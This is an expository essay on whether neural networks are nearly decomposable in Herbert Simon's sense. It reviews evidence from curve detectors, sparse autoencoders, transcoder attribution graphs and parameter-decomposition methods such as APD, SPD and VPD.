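# Near-decomposability as a premise of mechanistic interpretability: features, circuits and parameter decomposition

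## What is near-decomposability, and where does interpretability research assume it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers divide the network into parts and work out what each part does. This approach works only if the network has near-decomposability, meaning that components interact strongly within each part and weakly, though not negligibly, between parts. The social scientist Herbert Simon described this property in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using firms, molecules and an unevenly heated building as examples.

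A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by other numbers, called weights or parameters, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Each layer's outputs, called activations, change with the input. Each neuron produces one activation, so a layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which together form a single point in a space with 1,000 axes, called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another. Much of the field looks for meaning in these directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

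*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The review's test of understanding is whether someone can predict a network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or change the network to suit some purpose. Nobody can reach that understanding by reading the weights one at a time, since even the small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 67 million of them.

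### Rooms and cubicles

Simon defines a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, each of which is made of further subsystems, down to some lowest level. He then compares the interactions inside subsystems with those between them. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible next to the forces inside each molecule, so a physicist can treat the molecules as independent. Simon calls such a system decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules start to matter, and treating the molecules as independent becomes a first approximation. The second approximation is a theory of nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions between subsystems are "weak, but not negligible".

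His worked example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. The coefficient r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. It is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the matrix of these coefficients is nearly decomposable, meaning that the large entries all fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε.

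Simon states two propositions about systems with such a matrix. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them "in only an aggregate way".

A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is enough to see why. Let the coefficient be 1 within a room and 0.01 between cubicles that face each other through the room wall:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
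|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Each cubicle's temperature changes at a rate equal to the sum, over its neighbors, of the coefficient times the temperature difference. Any set of starting temperatures is a mixture of four patterns, and each pattern fades exponentially at its own rate. In the first, all four cubicles are equally warm, so nothing changes and the rate is 0. In the second, both cubicles in room A are one degree above average and both in room B are one degree below. A1 is then as warm as A2 but two degrees warmer than B1, so it cools at 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. In the third, A1 and B1 are one degree above average and A2 and B2 are one degree below. A1 then differs only from A2, by two degrees, so the rate is 1 × 2 = 2. In the fourth, A1 and B2 are one degree above average and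 A2 and B1 are one degree below, so A1 loses heat to both neighbors and the rate is 2 + 0.02 = 2.02.

So differences within a room shrink about 100 times faster than differences between rooms. Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. After 2 units of time, the gap inside each room has shrunk from 10 degrees to 0.2, while the gap between the rooms' averages has only shrunk from 20 degrees to 19.2. The second gap takes until time 200 to shrink by the same proportion as the first. The short-run proposition describes those first 2 units of time, when each room evens out almost independently of the other. The long-run proposition holds exactly here. Room A's average changes at a rate of 0.01 times the difference between the two averages, so the temperatures of B1 and B2 affect it only through their average.

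Simon says that nearly decomposable matrices are "vanishingly few" among all those thinkable, and that fewer qualify as ε gets smaller. He still thinks nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he acknowledges that some cases don't fit neatly. For example, an economy mostly splits into industries that trade heavily within themselves, but consumption has strong links to nearly everything, so he has to loosen his notion of decomposability to include the economy.

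### How weak is weak?

The number ε limits the size of each entry but not their sum, which can matter more in a system with many parts. While a room has only a few walls, a neuron can take input from thousands of other neurons.

Suppose a part has an internal coupling of strength 1 and 1,000 outside couplings of strength 0.01. If the signs of the outside couplings are random and independent, most of them cancel, and their total is typically about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3, which is about a third of the internal coupling. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10, ten times the internal coupling. Both cases satisfy ε = 0.01.

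*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image-recognition network, reports that neurons which detect curves get most of their input from earlier curve and line detectors. It also describes "a long tail of smaller connections to other features", but says the large connections seem to matter most. That may well be right, but it depends on whether the small connections add up or cancel on real images, which can't be determined from their individual sizes.

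The total effect also depends on how many of the outside parts are active at once. If only 20 of the 1,000 are active on a given input, the total can't exceed 0.2, even when all their effects have the same sign. A network could therefore have far too many connections to look nearly decomposable if you count them all, yet still behave as nearly decomposable on each input.

### From rooms to networks

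The analogy with the building fits less well here because nothing in an ordinary network settles toward equilibrium. The calculation ends after an input has passed through a fixed number of layers, so there is no obvious short run or long run. Simon tells parts apart by how strongly they are coupled and how fast they change, while interpretability researchers mostly tell them apart by which inputs they are needed for.

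Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons why a weight can be idle on an input. The weights may respond only to directions in activation space that are at right angles to the current activations, so the product is zero. Or the sum arriving at a neuron may be negative, in which case a neuron with the common ReLU activation function outputs zero.

Something like the long-run proposition holds better. One of the neurons in *Zoom In* detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. If its response depends only on whether a wheel is present, and not on which edges and curves revealed the wheel, then it depends on the wheel-detecting part in an aggregate way.

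Three claims are tangled together in the idea that a network comes apart, and they need different evidence.

Sparse use is the claim that only a few of a network's parts are needed on any one input. Researchers can test it by finding the smallest set of parts that reproduces the network's output on a given input and counting them.

Weak interaction is the claim that a part can be studied or removed without much disturbing what the others do. Counting isn't enough to test this, so researchers usually use ablation, removing or shrinking a part to see what changes. If the parts interact weakly, the effect of removing one should depend little on which others are present.

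Hierarchy is the claim that parts combine into larger parts, which combine again, so that we can describe each level with little detail from the level below.

None of these guarantees the others. The heated building has weak interaction without sparse use, since every cubicle exchanges heat all the time. Sparse use can also occur without weak interaction. Suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two parts each send it 0.8 on the rare inputs that need them. Either part alone produces an output of 0, but both together produce 0.6, so someone who studied them separately would conclude that neither does anything. As for hierarchy, Simon's example of a diamond counts as one under his definition, but a very flat one, because any number of carbon atoms can belong directly to the crystal. A network might likewise consist of many thousands of separable parts with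 no larger units between them and the whole.

### Where researchers state the premise

Interpretability researchers are fairly open about needing the premise. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review collects the views of researchers across the field, describe the aim as decomposing a network and studying "its parts in isolation". They divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. If the tests fail, the researcher improves either the hypotheses or the decomposition. Every step after the first assumes that the network has parts to find. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps the same scheme, offering a mathematical foundation for decomposition and leaving description and validation for separate treatment.

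Bushnaq and colleagues state the assumption most explicitly. They "take for granted" that a network relies on only some of its mechanisms (the parts of the algorithm it has learned) for any given input, or at least relies on some more than others. Otherwise, they write, networks would not be modular and "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units".

This is sparse use. Yet the same paper opens with a requirement for weak interaction, that reverse engineering needs parts "that we can study in relative isolation". A network could divide into weakly coupled parts, as the building does, without any sparse use, and it could have plenty of sparse use even if its parts make sense only together. Sparse use does make weak interaction more likely, though it doesn't establish it, because parts that are rarely needed at the same time have few chances to interfere, as in the arithmetic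 above, where 20 of 1,000 couplings were active.

The same researchers acknowledge that the premise is unproven. An earlier paper on splitting up a network's weights, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), describes the task as finding the individual mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that real networks have such mechanisms, and not only toy networks built to contain them. Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to decompose networks correctly is still a central unsolved problem. Philosophers who have looked at the field agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) mainly objects to the further assumption that there is a single true decomposition.

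The references show no sign that any of this came from Simon. He does not appear among the 44 works cited in *Zoom In*, the 73 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, or the long list in *Open Problems*. *Zoom In* takes its comparisons from cell biology and neuroscience, and the nearest thing to Simon in its references is a textbook on systems biology, the study of how networks of genes and proteins work.

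Missing citations don't prove that the field reached the idea independently, because the idea was already widespread in neighboring sciences. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, calls near-decomposability the "fundamental assumption" of those sciences, traces it to Simon, and names the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson among those who developed it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) draws on Bechtel's work and applies the philosophers' rules of thumb for decomposing a mechanism to interpretability research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Simon's idea is therefore linked to the field through philosophers who were describing research already under way.

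Schierwagen argues that brain science should give up the assumption of near-decomposability because strong nonlinear interactions leave no context-independent parts to isolate. The argument draws on the ecologist Richard Levins, who singled out systems whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". A trained network seems to be such a system, since training adjusts all the weights together. But Schierwagen criticizes a stricter version of the premise than Simon's, one in which interactions between components are "negligible". Simon explicitly ruled out that word, so a network whose components interact more than negligibly could still be nearly decomposable.

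Simon himself raised a doubt that is harder to answer. He wrote that if there are important complex systems without a hierarchic structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or see it as hierarchic because we miss the rest. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a method designed to find separable parts will return separable parts and leave whatever doesn't separate in its error. The most popular family of methods rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Sharkey and colleagues note that the error from these methods is not purely random, so the methods may be systematically missing some of the structure.

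## Can a network's activations be split into features and circuits?

Olah and colleagues gave an early answer in *Zoom In*, making three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a neural network and correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits of a handful of features or more. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They modeled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, knowing that his third had turned out to be badly wrong.

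If separately trained networks can be divided into the same parts, the divisions are less likely to be an accident of the method. This universality would therefore support near-decomposability, though it isn't part of the premise. In 2020 the evidence for it was anecdotal, as the essay stated. Curve detectors, for example, had been found in four well-known image networks.

### The curve detector

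The best-studied example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the essay's image-recognition network. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern what makes the neurons respond. When researchers adjust an image's pixels to activate one of the neurons as much as possible, the resulting image contains curves. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. The neuron also responds to artificial drawings of curves near that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When researchers rotate a photograph, one detector's response weakens as the response of the detector for the next angle strengthens, and together the detectors cover all 360 degrees.

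The other three arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve, so the neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The neurons that use the curve detectors' output respond to shapes like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand to carry out this algorithm, and the result closely imitated the original neurons.

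That handwritten circuit is the closest the essay comes to testing near-decomposability. The researchers wrote it from what they understood and left out a "long tail" of smaller weights, many of which they didn't understand. If those weights were important together, the copy should have failed. But the test covers only one family of neurons in an early layer, where features are about as simple as they get, and the essay doesn't rule out that these neurons have some rare second use.

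### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images built to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle property they share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which of the 25 it is for, and removing it disturbs them all.

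"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector that responds to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

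For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has to carry three features, and each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A later layer reads a feature's strength by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction, and sets negative readings to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the feature is recovered perfectly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its actual strength.

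Features interfere much less in larger layers, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 here. But some interference remains whenever features are active together, so weak interaction in a network with superposition depends on few features being active at once.

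In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to eliminate polysemantic neurons by training language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally likely, and each has its own correct next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Because this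 loss is lower, training pushes the model toward the neuron with two meanings.

### Learning a dictionary

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and look for better units in its activations. This is the aim of sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. The encoder takes a layer's activations x and works out how active each feature is:

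f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(x − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub>)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

x̂ = b<sub>d</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the activity of feature i, d<sub>i</sub> is its direction (a vector of length 1), W<sub>e</sub> is a matrix of learned weights, and b<sub>d</sub> and b<sub>e</sub> are learned constants. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

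loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. Without the penalty, the problem has no unique solution, because 512 numbers can be written as a mixture of 4,096 directions in infinitely many ways. The penalty narrows the choice by favoring mixtures of few directions.

The penalty enforces sparse use, or something close to it, by keeping few features active on each input, whether or not later layers use them. The reconstruction term enforces none of the three claims, only that the features together account for the activations. Neither term enforces weak interaction, because the loss doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with a feature. Neither enforces hierarchy, because the dictionary is a flat list.

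One advantage of ignoring later layers during training is that a feature's effect on the output can serve as independent evidence, and Bricken and colleagues use it this way.

They studied a very small transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. This one had a single attention layer and a single MLP layer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

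One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script, and the neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share, which is roughly what we would expect if features interact weakly.

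To see how much the dictionary missed, they replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the MLP's output, so the features recovered 79% of its contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. As a control, they also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to just one token and most of the others made little sense, so the interpretable features in the original model don't come only from patterns in the text.

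However, weak interaction between features is easier to find in a one-layer model. The model's output depends almost linearly on the features, so their effects add up nearly by construction. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the results less likely to carry over to deeper networks.

### From features to circuits

In a deeper network, a sparse autoencoder can identify the features before and after an MLP, but it doesn't show how the first set produces the second. This is because each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, addressed this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping few units active. The influence of one feature on another then splits into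 a part that varies with the input and a part that is the same for every input. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In this version, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

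| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In both models, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. The penalty is designed to produce such low numbers, so they are weak evidence about the network unless the error is also low, and 21.7% is high. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

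To study a particular prompt, they add the error back so that the substitute's output exactly matches the original. They also hold fixed the attention patterns (which tokens the model draws information from) and a rescaling step. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph. A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, but removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses only about 20% of the explanation.

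In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes that the answer ends in 5 and others estimate its size. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. That's good evidence that the paths are separable. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, when the same logic predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

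More systematic tests gave mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the substitute and original networks and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a circuit diagram that is roughly right over a few steps may be unreliable over many.

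The most telling result for near-decomposability comes from the connections between features that don't depend on any prompt. Millions of features share the same channel between layers, so nearly every feature connects to every other, and some connections are strong even though the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to unrelated concepts. Weighting each connection by how often its two features were active together produced many more top connections that made sense. So the connections don't look nearly decomposable on their own, but they come closer when the weighting reflects how the network uses them.

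This correction can miss suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active at the same time. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active features unless someone adds the inactive ones by hand.

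The graphs also do not explain attention, which the method holds fixed. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The substitute may also compute the right output differently from the original network. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

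Other laboratories have adopted the method despite these problems. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind.

### Do dictionaries find natural units?

A larger dictionary often splits one feature from a smaller dictionary into several. This is called feature splitting, and it is not what we would expect if features were the natural units of a network, because a larger dictionary should then find the same features as a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their 512-feature dictionary, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. The features did not always divide like the branches of a tree, since some merged as well as split.

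Bricken and colleagues argue that the split is meaningful. One of the three features responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. This distinction is useful to the model because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to start with another digit. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which nobody had thought to look for. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize that set.

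That conjecture is less reassuring for a large model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew. They worked around this by grouping related features by hand, which they admit is laborious and probably loses information.

Feature absorption is a more awkward problem, because a feature that seems general fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the network represents New York as a "US city" direction plus a separate "New York" direction at right angles to it, each at strength 1. A dictionary with those two features has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when the text mentions New York.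 If the dictionary instead replaces its "New York" feature with one pointing halfway between the two directions, that feature alone reconstructs the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors the second dictionary, where the "US city" feature is inactive on New York even though the network itself uses the general direction there.

This weakens the case for reading a dictionary's features as the network's own parts, since here the dictionary misdescribes a network that does have clean directions. A defender can fairly reply that the fault is in the penalty, not the network, and that a better method might avoid it.

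Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea of natural units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary lacked, so the smaller one was incomplete. They also trained a second dictionary on the first one's directions and found that many could be split further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". They recommended either looking for another method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Choosing the size by task keeps dictionaries useful but means giving up the claim that any one of them is the right division.

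Dictionaries also differ when only the random starting point changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and found that only about 30% of the features matched between runs. The best counterevidence is from Bricken and colleagues, who compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models. For a typical feature in one, the closest feature in the other had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features do seem to recur more reliably than neurons, at least in a tiny model with a modest dictionary. That supports calling them better units than neurons, but it doesn't show that they are the fundamental ones.

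### Changing priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. The main test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers that used the autoencoders' features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a broader move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems with a measurable benefit for safety.

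The result counts against using dictionaries to find things that researchers can already name and have labeled examples of. It's weaker evidence against using them for discovery, where nobody knows in advance what to look for, as with the base64 feature. Researchers at Anthropic still use dictionaries, and their *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and present a new variant.

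The priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team have also "shifted substantially" over the past year, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehavior by deployed models and the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency, and a perfectly decomposable network could still take too long to decompose.

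## Can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Sparse autoencoders describe only what a network represents, and transcoders replace a layer with a network of a different form, which can compute things the original layer couldn't. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell which of the original weights perform a computation, and so how to edit them.

In January 2025, a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed dividing up the weights directly. Their paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, the weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but the researchers contend that a single vector of the same length contains all of them. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network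 uses the fact, and on no others.

### Components that add up to the weights

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains a set of such vectors, called parameter components. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Run the original network and use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each weight changes, to estimate how much each component matters.
2. Add up only the components with the highest scores and run the network again with that sum as its weights.
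3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two runs, so it is low when a few components can reproduce the output. The simplicity loss penalizes components that involve many layers or high-rank matrices. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction.

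The researchers tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One compressed five features into two dimensions, and a larger one compressed 40 into ten. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but were about 11% too small in the first network and 7% too small in the second.

Another network had only 50 neurons but computed 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of the components at random, keeping those needed for the input, the output usually changed little. But some components also helped compute a second function, and removing one of these caused larger errors when the input required that function. Spreading the neurons over two layers made such mixed components more common.

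APD requires too much memory and computation for real networks because each component is as large as the network itself. Using ten thousand components for a network with 67 million weights would mean storing 670 billion numbers. Researchers also have to choose in advance how many components to use in the second run, and a poor choice spoils the result.

### Removing parts in any combination

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a less computationally demanding method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store.

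SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned score, called causal importance, for how far the network needs each subcomponent on a given input. The score g runs from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with a score of 1 always stays at full strength. One with a score of 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and one with a score of 0 can be anywhere from full strength to completely removed. Training penalizes both high scores and changes in the network's output, so a score should stay high only if weakening that subcomponent would change the output.

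Random masking directly tests for weak interaction, at least among the parts that an input doesn't need, because those parts must be removable in any combination. APD tests only one combination, removing all the low-scoring components at once. Suppose one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so APD could treat both as unnecessary. But removing just one shifts the output by 3, and random masking will reveal this.

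Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower without toppling it. The comparison also illustrates the difficulty, since two components, like two blocks, may each be safe to remove only while the other is in place.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example in their later work on language models: a separate component for every training input, built to give the right output on that input alone. This lookup table would pass a test that removes every component except the one for the current input, though it would explain nothing about how the network works. It fails when some of the other components are left in, because they interfere.

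The masks keep every part with a score of 1 at full strength, so they don't test how those parts interact with each other.

### A small language model

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones. In May 2026, Goodfire published a version for language models, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Random masks are unlikely to include the most damaging combination, so VPD also searches for it by adjusting the masks step by step to disrupt the output as much as possible. Training then makes the decomposition more resistant to those masks. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are necessary for many inputs, which encourages it to put unrelated functions in separate subcomponents.

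Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed about 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) for each token.

| What they kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
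| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. With only the subcomponents that score above 0, the model has about the same loss as the original had 12% of the way through training.

These results support sparse use as an approximation. But removing all subcomponents with a score of 0 does more harm than leaving them in at random strengths, so together they still contribute something.

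The number of subcomponents needed for a prediction can depend heavily on the test. In one prompt, the model had to close a pair of angle brackets around "u, v". Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict the closing bracket when the researchers removed all the others at once, but the same 14 failed completely when a search chose which of the others to leave in. For a closing bracket slightly earlier in the prompt, a set chosen to withstand such a search had 162 subcomponents.

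On the same prompt, two of the necessary subcomponents seem to interact only weakly. The original model gave the closing bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 15.8%, and removing the other lowered it to 24.3%, which divides the odds by 6.4 and 3.8 respectively. If the two effects were independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, for a probability of 4.8%. The measured probability was 4.6%, though this is only one pair on one prompt.

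Parts can also be separable even when the model uses them on most tokens. For example, the model needs one pair of subcomponents in its second attention layer on more than 96% of tokens. The pair directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect on it.

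Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained on each layer separately. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones increased the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

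Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and their loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5 when they instead received activations altered by the transcoders before them. Others were trained on altered activations and did badly on the original ones, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's results hardly changed between conditions, which is an advantage for studying parts separately, even though VPD no longer had the lowest loss.

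VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when the number available varied eightfold, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given.

Finally, the researchers edited by hand a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They changed its write direction to favor the letter "o", which turns emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, though the researchers admit that they picked an easy case, and a small add-on trained on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects.

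### Average case and worst case

VPD's training includes a search for damaging masks, but a longer search can still find some. The search can weaken only the subcomponents that the importance scores mark as unnecessary and the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. The table shows how far the masked model's predictions diverge from the original's as the search takes more steps (0 means they are identical).

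| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67.2 when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero. On this scale, removing supposedly unnecessary parts can therefore do 60% as much damage as zeroing all the matrices.

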